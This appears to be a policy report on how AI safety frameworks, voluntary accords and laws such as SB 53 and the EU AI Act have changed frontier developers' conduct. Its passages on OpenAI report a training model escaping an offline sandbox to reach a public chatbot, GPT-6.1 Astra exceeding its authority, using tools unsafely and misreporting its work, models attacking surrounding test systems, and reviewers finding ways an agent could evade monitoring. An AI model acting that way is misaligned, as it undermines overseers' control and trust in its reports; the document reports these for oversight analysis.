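OpenAI's experience with Astra, its most capable model line in 2026, is the clearest case of a framework imposing a burden on a company. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards, during development as well as release, for any model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability, such as the ability to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level and began monitoring every use of the model with tools.

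OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company expanded its monitoring. Before the summer, OpenAI mainly monitored its staff's use of frontier models and the largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. It left some training and use that involved tools unmonitored. From August, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators.

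OpenAI says the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company also moved Astra's work into more isolated computer systems, but many tasks had yet to be moved when it published these figures on 18 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to cross the Critical threshold. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, but had already restarted the largest training run on 28 August. It now considered the safeguards sufficient and released the model that month.

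OpenAI would probably have tightened its security after the Hugging Face break-in even without a written threshold, so the framework was not the only cause of this delay. But the framework probably affected where OpenAI focused the extra effort, because the strictest rules applied specifically to Astra and hacking-related work, and OpenAI tied them to the Critical level.

The framework did not predict that OpenAI would pause. The company did so even though it has a clause about rivals that allows it to loosen its requirements. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down because its own safeguards were strong enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

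In August OpenAI said that staff should pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. On 20 September a research model in training that was supposed to be offline used a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If this alert was of the most serious kind, the monitoring worked as promised, but staff took several times longer than they should have to stop the run. Without the changes it made in August, OpenAI might not have noticed the escape so quickly.

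### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but shelved the model on 28 September. In tests, it had sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to users.

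Customers pay for models that persist with difficult tasks, as GPT-6.1 did, so OpenAI gave up a commercially valuable product while rivals were releasing new models. But the loss was limited, because GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

It is less clear that a public commitment led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and GPT-6 Astra had already gone on sale after crossing the highest one for hacking. GPT-6.1 failed OpenAI's internal release standard because of its behaviour. OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to sell it, since customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

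OpenAI's own evidence about its models had also recently come into question. While preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, the company designed very difficult hacking tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, Mint reports. Both results may be right, since the tests measured different things, but they show how much a release decision can depend on which tests a company chooses.

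OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its stricter requirements were slowing the pace of releases. Its release dates don't clearly show this. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 to selected partners in June, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, at fairly steady gaps of two or three months. The requirements may still have slowed it, if AI tools would otherwise have let the company release models faster. OpenAI also had an interest in making the claim, because several states were suing it over safety that autumn.

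On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Its paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, compares the ideal to the safety arguments that aviation and nuclear companies prepare, but treats that standard as an aspiration. The requirement would apply during training, earlier than most of the 2023 promises do.

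### What outside reviewers could see

Until 2026, nearly everything outsiders knew about compliance came from the companies themselves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, began to change that with two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, on terms Anthropic agreed to.

The first review appeared in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence.

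METR had much more access for its second review, including to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automating AI research. An outside reviewer can therefore disagree with the company about whether a threshold has been crossed, which is the question a framework exists to settle. The disagreement had no automatic consequence, since no commitment gives METR the power to stop anything.

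METR also found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had "redacted a lot" from that analysis because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The second reason is plausible, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence.

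METR tested OpenAI too, spending three weeks with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, looking for ways an AI agent inside the company could escape monitoring. It found several. It also found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began in July, although OpenAI's August account described the largest of those runs as a focus of its earlier monitoring. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models, but it was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in at the time, so the change cannot be attributed to the review alone.

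On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, for example, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

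In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes OpenAI's programme for embedding evaluators but argues that it falls short of that promise. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman promised. If Mowshowitz is right, a weak industry-wide commitment gave OpenAI a way to back out of a stronger one it had made alone. The programme is only in its first phase, so OpenAI could still widen access.

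### Do commitments only record what companies already do?

Sceptics argue that companies commit only to what they were going to do anyway, and the September accord supports this view. Its signatories agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and report to a committee of independent board members, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that some of the companies were already taking such steps or had promised to. OpenAI had begun its new monitoring in August. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and set no penalty for breaking it.

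The 2023 scores fit the same view, since companies did best on promises that matched their interests. The timing of the frameworks fits it too, because the three leading companies had written theirs before governments asked for them at any summit.

Supporters of the commitments respond that writing down a practice makes it harder to abandon quietly. Wang and colleagues could score sixteen companies only because the White House had published a list of promises. Calvin could accuse Anthropic of abandoning a commitment because Anthropic had once made it, and critics could compare two versions of a public document and see that OpenAI had added a clause about its rivals. But this criticism has not obviously led either company to restore what it removed.

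The commitments may have influenced governments more than companies. Amazon's Shannon Kellogg said in 2024 that the White House promises were a foundation for the company's work with policymakers around the world, according to the newsletter Transformer. Amazon had a reason to praise an approach without penalties, but several people made a similar point to the newsletter, saying that voluntary promises let officials see how a policy might work before they write a law. Chris Painter of METR said voluntary testing could not be enough forever and called for outside assessments "with teeth".

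California and the European Union later legally required the largest developers to publish frameworks. They could draw on several years of companies' own documents for a workable idea of what to require. OpenAI (2026) says its separate Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, explains how its practices match California's law and the EU's code of practice. The company's older framework still covers practices that go beyond the law.

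A company that writes one framework for legal compliance and keeps a separate voluntary one can more easily weaken the voluntary one. Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first to do this, and that its compliance framework is weaker than its main one and has no binding rules about how the company uses its models internally. A regulator can hold Anthropic only to the compliance framework, and Anthropic can revise the main one whenever it likes.

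## What have binding laws changed?

Companies cannot rewrite laws the way OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their own safety promises. The best-measured effect of binding laws so far is on when and where companies release their models. Some models have been released later in Europe than in the United States, and some have not been released in Europe at all.

### Models that reached Europe late

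*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the European Union and 7% in the United Kingdom, relative to the United States. Meta's rates were the highest, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

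GovAI counted 68 cases of delayed or blocked releases and judged that regulation was the main cause of 56. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The 68 cases seem to be the EU and UK cases added together, with a model withheld from both counted twice, since 11% of 375 releases in the EU is about 41 and 7% in the UK is about 26. If the causes were similar in both places, regulation delayed or blocked about 9% of releases in the EU.

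Most of the delays came from data protection law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and regulators were slow to clarify what that meant for training AI. Models that handle images, sound or live video seem to have met greater barriers than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's newer AI Act had delayed releases. But the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) began only in August 2025, and GovAI's data end before August 2026, when the European Commission could start enforcing them. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers later.

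The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. People in the UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capability index. People in the EU waited once, for 71 days, to use Claude 3 Opus on Anthropic's website, although European programmers could build applications with it as soon as Americans could.

Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026 the four companies released every public model in the EU and the UK without delay, although they gave some models, such as Claude Mythos, only to selected partners. GovAI suggests that companies now have more experienced legal departments and stronger commercial reasons to launch everywhere, and that regulators have clarified how data protection law applies. It thinks that, after the US order that shut off Fable 5 in June, American security concerns may be a greater barrier to European access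 than European regulation is.

GovAI's comparison with the United States would miss any delay that European law caused everywhere. If a company postponed a worldwide launch by a month to satisfy European regulators, the comparison would show no delay in Europe.

### Do companies give the real reason for a delay?

GovAI inferred the causes from public sources, without inside access to the companies, and calls its attributions tentative. A company's own explanation could therefore influence the result. An American company may find it convenient to blame a rule, as may the Chinese companies that complain about chip controls.

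Meta's dispute with the EU shows how hard it is to tell why companies delay products there. In May 2024 Meta told Europeans that it would train its AI on their public posts unless they objected, but it paused the plan when Ireland's data protection regulator said the plan broke the GDPR. Meta then withheld from the EU its multimodal Llama models, which handle images and sound as well as text, and blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". That September, more than 50 companies signed an open letter, drafted by Meta, that called for changes to the GDPR. CEPA, a think tank focused on transatlantic relations, reports that many European policymakers believed companies were delaying products to make a political point.

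Meta withheld its multimodal AI models from the EU but planned to release them in the UK, where data protection law is similar, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. The difference could be political, since Meta wanted the EU to change its rules. GovAI attributes it to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify it. The text of the law cannot explain much of the difference, since the EU and UK share most of it.

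Commentators can also blame the wrong law. When OpenAI left Europe out of the 2024 launch of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, press reports pointed to the AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, notes that the ban covers only workplaces and schools, which makes the connection doubtful. OpenAI launched the feature across the EU that October.

The evidence is strongest where a regulator acted before the company did. Google postponed its Bard chatbot in Europe after the Irish regulator raised concerns, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the Italian regulator's order. The law clearly caused the delay or block in such cases, even if the company hoped to gain something by complaining about it.

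### Did European law reduce innovation?

A company can launch a model late in Europe without changing how it builds the next one. The pause on training with Europeans' posts did affect development, because Meta lost some of its training data. Critics of EU regulation also claim, more broadly, that rules discourage research. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, argued in a 2024 report that compliance work diverts companies' resources from research to paperwork.

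In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) tested the claim on the GDPR, the AI Act and the European Green Deal, a climate programme announced in 2019. For each, they compared growth in European Patent Office applications in the relevant technology between the EU, the United States and the rest of the world.

| Rules and technology | Years compared | EU | US | Rest of world |
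|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, privacy technology | 2015–17 with 2019–22 | +23% | +47% | +40% |
| Green Deal, climate technology | 2016–18 with 2019–21 | +20% | +3% | +25% |
| AI Act, core AI | 2016–20 with 2021 | +98% | +79% | +102% |

European patenting grew in all three fields, and in two of them it grew faster than American patenting. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the rules did not suppress innovation and that they encouraged it when combined with public funding. But European patenting grew more slowly than patenting in the rest of the world in all three fields.

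The AI Act row cannot show what the Act did, because its "after" period is only 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. The EU did not adopt it until 2024. At most, the row shows that the proposal did not deter inventors within months. The paper suggests that companies respond to policy signals before a law takes effect, because a running count of EU policy documents predicts AI patents better than the date of the Act does. However, a running count can only go up, and AI patents were rising fast in most of the world, so the two would have risen together even if policy had no effect.

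The GDPR is a better test, because the EU passed it without a matching subsidy programme. In the raw figures, Tomić and Dragičević found that European patents in privacy technology grew half as fast as American ones, which is the closest their paper comes to finding harm. When they kept only the patents they treat as high-quality, those with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, European growth rose to 71%, against 44% for the United States. This filter may partly reflect geography rather than quality, since European countries are small and close together and their inventors have more reason to work across borders.

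They also built a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of other countries whose patenting had followed the EU's before the GDPR. After the GDPR, privacy technology's share of patents was 4.6 percentage points lower in Europe than in the mix. But this gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). When they repeated the analysis as if each of eleven other countries had passed the law instead, some showed gaps as large. The same method showed no significant effect of the AI Act, but only one year of data was available.

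Another of their results, which has had wider appeal, is that across 33 countries, strict regulation explained only about 2% of the difference in research spending between the EU and the United States, far less than the mix of industries, public research budgets or fragmented capital markets did. This result depends on an index of product market regulation, which mostly measures barriers to competition and captures little of privacy or AI law. The yearly figures are more persuasive because the gap in research spending grew from 0.82% of GDP in 2005 to 1.40% in 2023 without speeding up when any of the three sets of rules arrived.

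The paper is reasonable evidence that the GDPR did not cause European research to collapse. It provides little evidence about frontier AI, because patents are a poor guide to that field and the AI Act is too new.

### Safety documents before and after the law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) reports that these large developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers, and send the state a quarterly summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

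According to the text of SB 53, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. So the law did not create the leading frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the overlap between laws and company practice as a "complex coevolution between governments and companies".

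SB 53 led companies to publish new documents. In December 2025, two weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework and said it had supported the law (*Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025). OpenAI published its own compliance document in May 2026. These documents matter mainly because a company that makes a materially false statement about its compliance now risks a penalty. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (a report on what a model can do and how the company tested it). Fortune (2025) described this as an apparent breach of Google's voluntary commitments, but Google was not fined. Under SB 53, a large developer that does this can be fined.

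The EU rules may have had more effect on companies that had been slower to publish. xAI replaced its draft framework with a finished one in August 2025, the month the EU duties began. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that xAI also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. But xAI was six months late with the framework it had promised at the Seoul summit, so the EU may only have added pressure. Mistral, which had published no framework by the Seoul deadline, signed the whole code, but Meta has not signed it.

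Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a framework for any model that the Act treats as a systemic risk (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). A framework that goes only to the AI Office, like the summaries that companies send to California, could change what a company does without outsiders knowing.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers added sections to their frameworks in 2025 on dangers such as harmful manipulation and models that act against their developers' intentions. The Commission expects the most advanced developers to address both harmful manipulation and loss of control, so the code may have prompted these sections, though researchers were also publishing more about both dangers at the time.

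It is much harder to establish whether the law has changed how companies test their models. The clearest change in practice in 2026 came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, when the company decided to monitor far more of its own training and testing.

### Summaries of training data

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This requirement is a better test of the law's effect than safety frameworks are, because companies facing copyright lawsuits have good reasons not to publish such a summary voluntarily.

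Days after enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, had found 39 public summaries and judged that about 20 more were missing. Many of the 39 had appeared since its previous count, as the deadline approached, so the law almost certainly caused companies to publish them. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) graded 38 of the 39 and gave mostly Cs for transparency and Cs and Ds for usefulness.

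Under the official template, developers should list the websites their crawlers copied, but none did. Most said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody can tell which pages it included. Google covered whole families of models with one document. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for the related GPT-5.6 Sol, although this may be legal if Sol is built on Luna. The group found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

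Most companies therefore met the letter of the duty, or came close, while disclosing as little as they could. An author still can't tell from these summaries whether a company trained on her website.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies around the world follow the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, while the AI Act had left "only faint traces". Only Mistral, a French company, referred to the Act explicitly. By then the GDPR had been in force for seven years and the Act's duties for model developers for about three months, so the Act may eventually have as much influence.

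### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission has mostly asked questions so far. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. One set covered safety, security and outside testing. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

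In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The questions were a reasonable start, but they came months after the events. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The break-in became public just before the Commission's powers began. Campaigners have since urged EU leaders to follow up the questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

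The EU AI Act's maximum fines are much higher than California's. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum for breaking the Act's rules on labelling AI content as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for developers of general-purpose models is the same. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large developer the law covers.

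In October the Commission's procedure for imposing fines was still a draft. Under the draft, each of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year period in which the Commission can fine a company, up to ten years in total (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The extra time would help an office that expects to work slowly. Agence Europe reported earlier in the year that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027.

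Fines do little about models that people can download. After DeepSeek launched its chatbot in January 2025, Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but Italians could still download the model's weights from Hugging Face and other sites. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) recommends giving such hosting sites legal duties. Until something like that happens, the Act most constrains the American companies that sell access to models on their own servers and have European customers to lose, and those are largely the companies that already published the most.

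### China's approval system

China controls the release of AI services more directly. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The assessment mostly covers banned content, including political content. The rules exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China.

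The rules appear to have delayed the first Chinese chatbots by some months. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, when the first group of companies received approval. Baidu may have needed part of that time anyway, since it was still improving the bot and had to find enough chips to serve the public. Approval then became fairly common. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

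Registration does not seem to have held back the development of Chinese models. Chinese developers have complied with the rules while staying within four to eight months of the leading American models. The rules affect what a chatbot in China will say more than how capable it is. They also show that a government can require approval before release without stopping its companies from releasing models often. However, the Chinese assessment is not mainly a test for the dangers that worry American and British testers, such as hacking.

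### Bills that failed and bills that are pending

Members of Congress had proposed several laws to regulate frontier AI by early December 2026 but had passed none. Soares reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, some lawmakers wanted to require a "kill switch" that would let developers suspend or shut down a model facing severe risks. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI, but Illinois passed a law on frontier models in July 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, and their victory may improve the prospects for a federal law.

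The best-known failed bill is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 after objections from the technology industry. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, then wrote the narrower SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the two bills, and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the Illinois law.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | SB 315, Illinois |
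|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in July 2026, main duties from 2028 |
| Independent audits | Every year | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |

SB 1047 would also have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, those caps would have been far higher than SB 53's $1 million.

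The veto therefore left California without the audits and larger penalties, at least for now. It also affects which incidents developers must report. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it leads to death or injury, and deception by a model counts if the model uses it to get around its developer's safety controls. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer might argue that it need not report a similar event. Wiener said in February that it was too early to judge how well SB 53 works, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also predicted that rules on outside audits could return under California's next governor. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state published recommendations for further AI safety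 laws on 18 November.

The most visible response to these bills has been lobbying. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), Meta lobbied against SB 1047, opposed New York's law on frontier models through industry groups, and argued that federal law should override state rules. Failed and pending bills could also push companies to improve voluntarily, to try to show that a law is unnecessary. The deadline that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted at the Seoul summit is a better explanation than SB 1047 for when they published their first safety frameworks, a little over four months after the bill was vetoed.

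## Why is the effect of a policy on AI hard to measure?

The Seoul deadline best explains why Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published safety frameworks in February 2025, but the timing alone cannot rule out other causes, such as the coming European rules or plans the companies already had. Most of the methods economists and political scientists use to separate such causes need a comparison group that the policy did not affect, a clear start date and many observations. AI policy usually has a start date of some kind, but rarely the other two.

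### Four methods and what they need

In a classic example of difference-in-differences, a 1994 study, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared the change in employment at fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with the change in neighboring Pennsylvania, which had not. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy.

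Comparing affected and unaffected groups works well for some questions about AI. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026) proposes testing whether new AI models affect the quality of the local power supply by comparing utilities that serve AI data centres with utilities that don't. This is feasible because there are many utilities and companies announce when they release models. But a law like SB 53 covers all the leading American developers at once, so none of them can serve as the unaffected group.

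A policy can have one official start date but affect people or companies at different times. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that pushed its programmers to use AI tools. The programmers started in different months, so when the researchers simulated a sudden jump in each one's output and lined everyone up by the date of the company's order, the jump looked like a gradual rise. They therefore lined up the programmers by when each first used AI. Chip rules pose the same problem, because a rule affects each Chinese company only when that company's stockpile runs low, and outsiders don't know when that is.

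When no single comparison is similar enough, synthetic control uses a weighted average of several. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) illustrates the method with the effect of German reunification on West German incomes. The stand-in for a West Germany that never reunified was 42% Austria, 22% the United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands. The weights come only from data before 1990, and the estimated effect is the gap in incomes that later opened between West Germany and the stand-in. To test whether such a gap could be due to chance, researchers repeat the analysis as if each comparison country had had the policy and count how many of the gaps are as large, as Tomić and Dragičević did with the GDPR.

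The smallest p-value that check can give is one divided by the number of units, including the affected one. Tomić and Dragičević had eleven comparison countries, so if they calculated the p-value in the standard way, it could not have been below 1/12, or about 8%, however much harm the law had done. Reaching the usual 5% threshold takes at least 19 comparison units. A study of a rule that bound only Anthropic, with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as comparisons, could not produce a p-value below 20%.

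A weighted average of other countries also cannot match a country that is ahead of all of them. Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, so no such average can stand in for the United States. Abadie suggests comparing growth rates instead when this happens, though these are usually noisier.

An event study works only if nothing else relevant happened in the weeks around the event. Jin and colleagues studied many GitHub projects but only four events, and the first two, the CHIPS Act and the October 2022 chip rule, were 59 days apart. With a window of five weeks on each side, the weeks after the first event overlap the weeks before the second by more than a week. Adding projects would not fix this, because every project was exposed to the same four events.

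Process tracing needs only one case. A researcher follows a decision through drafts, emails and interviews, looking for evidence that would exist under one explanation but not the others. A draft of Meta's framework from before the Seoul summit would suggest that Meta had planned one anyway, while an email with instructions to finish it before the Paris summit would suggest that the deadline had an effect. Researchers need access to these records, which AI companies keep private.

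Sometimes a comparison group disappears by accident. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreign users of Fable 5 in June 2026, American users would have been an excellent comparison group.

### The main obstacles

| Obstacle | A case | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| There are very few developers | Three companies set every record by a reasoning model on Epoch's index from September 2024 to August 2026 | One company's luck can look like a policy's effect, or hide it |
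| Companies act before a rule starts | Chinese companies stockpiled H20s before the April 2025 ban | Sales before the rule look too high, and the shortage arrives late |
| A policy copies what companies already do | Three leading developers had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit | The policy gets credit for existing practice |
| The policy also affects the comparison group | Some chips that China could not buy probably went to American companies | The gap widens by more than China's loss |
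| Several things change at once | The rule on renting chips came in the same autumn as new defences against distillation | Nobody can divide the effect between them |
| Only public disclosure shows the outcome | Researchers scored the White House commitments from companies' own documents | The score partly measures openness |
| Interested parties assign blame or credit | Meta blamed European rules for withholding its models while lobbying to change them | The error can go either way |

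Researchers can allow for some of these problems. If companies react early, Abadie suggests moving the policy's start date in the data back to before anyone could have reacted. This does little harm, because months when nothing happened will show no effect. When a policy also affects the comparison group, the problem is harder to fix, because the most similar comparisons are often the most affected. The United States is the only other country with developers on the scale of China's largest, but it probably gained some of the chips China lost. France gained less, but France's Mistral is too small to show what ByteDance would have done with unlimited chips.

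Advocates can also use the same result to support different arguments. CSIS used its study of thirty American and allied chip companies to argue that the controls had not harmed those companies' innovation. Abiri cites apparently the same study to argue that the controls do little to preserve an advantage, although the study covered no Chinese companies.

Conclusions about the gap between American and Chinese AI can also reverse within weeks when the test changes. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench in autumn 2026, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence said that China's progress cast doubt on how long American supremacy would last. In November the best Chinese model was 18 points behind on a different index, and Tom's Hardware linked the growing gap to chip rules and distillation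 defences. The chip rule was only days old, so it can hardly have affected the models on the index.

### When a policy changes the data

A policy can also change what people disclose, so the data may suggest an effect that did not happen. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, Chinese announcements of new supercomputers often led to American sanctions. In 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers for a database that Epoch AI maintains. They think the chip controls may have made Chinese owners even more secretive, especially owners of smuggled chips.

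The researchers concluded that this secrecy had little effect on their data, because their figures for China consistently covered 10% to 20% of the country's total as estimated by the market research firm IDC. The figures below are in units of 10¹⁹ operations per second.

| End of year | China's computing power in the database | IDC's estimate of the total | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.5 | 26.0 | 13% |
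| 2023 | 4.2 | 41.7 | 10% |
| 2024 | 14.6 | 72.5 | 20% |

A share can double while staying between 10% and 20%, as it did here. In the database, China's computing power grew by 21% in 2023, the first full year after the October 2022 chip rule, and then became three and a half times as large in 2024. In IDC's figures, it grew by 60% and then by 74%. A reader who had only the database might conclude that the first rule nearly stopped China's growth and that the stricter rule of October 2023 failed completely. IDC's figures support neither conclusion, though they are also estimates and may miss smuggled chips.

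The error is large compared with the effect researchers are looking for. By the end of 2025 the controls had removed perhaps a seventh to a third of the computing power China would otherwise have had, and a doubling of coverage could easily hide a loss of that size. Coverage is also worst for the chips Nvidia designed for China in response to the rules. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found at least 20% of all H100s but only about 2% of the A800s, H800s and H20s.

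Research can make the data worse. Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese systems and rounds their figures to one significant digit, partly because of reports that coverage by American think tanks had made Chinese sources less open, according to its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025). A cluster that grew from 14,000 chips to 16,000 would therefore seem to double, from 10,000 to 20,000. Epoch may give trusted researchers the exact figures.

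The same problem makes it hard to tell how far Chinese developers have switched to Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* finds no evidence of which hardware was used for at least 40% of leading models. Among notable developers, only Zhipu had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips, although news reports say DeepSeek also trains on them. Companies may have political or legal reasons not to disclose that they use Huawei chips or smuggled Nvidia chips.

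American companies may be just as reluctant to mention Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies often mention Qwen and DeepSeek in papers, while American patents almost never do. They suspect that lawyers and compliance staff filter out the names. Delay may explain part of the difference, since patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing. Still, a study that relied on patents would probably underestimate how much American companies use Chinese models.

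### How large a delay would stand out?

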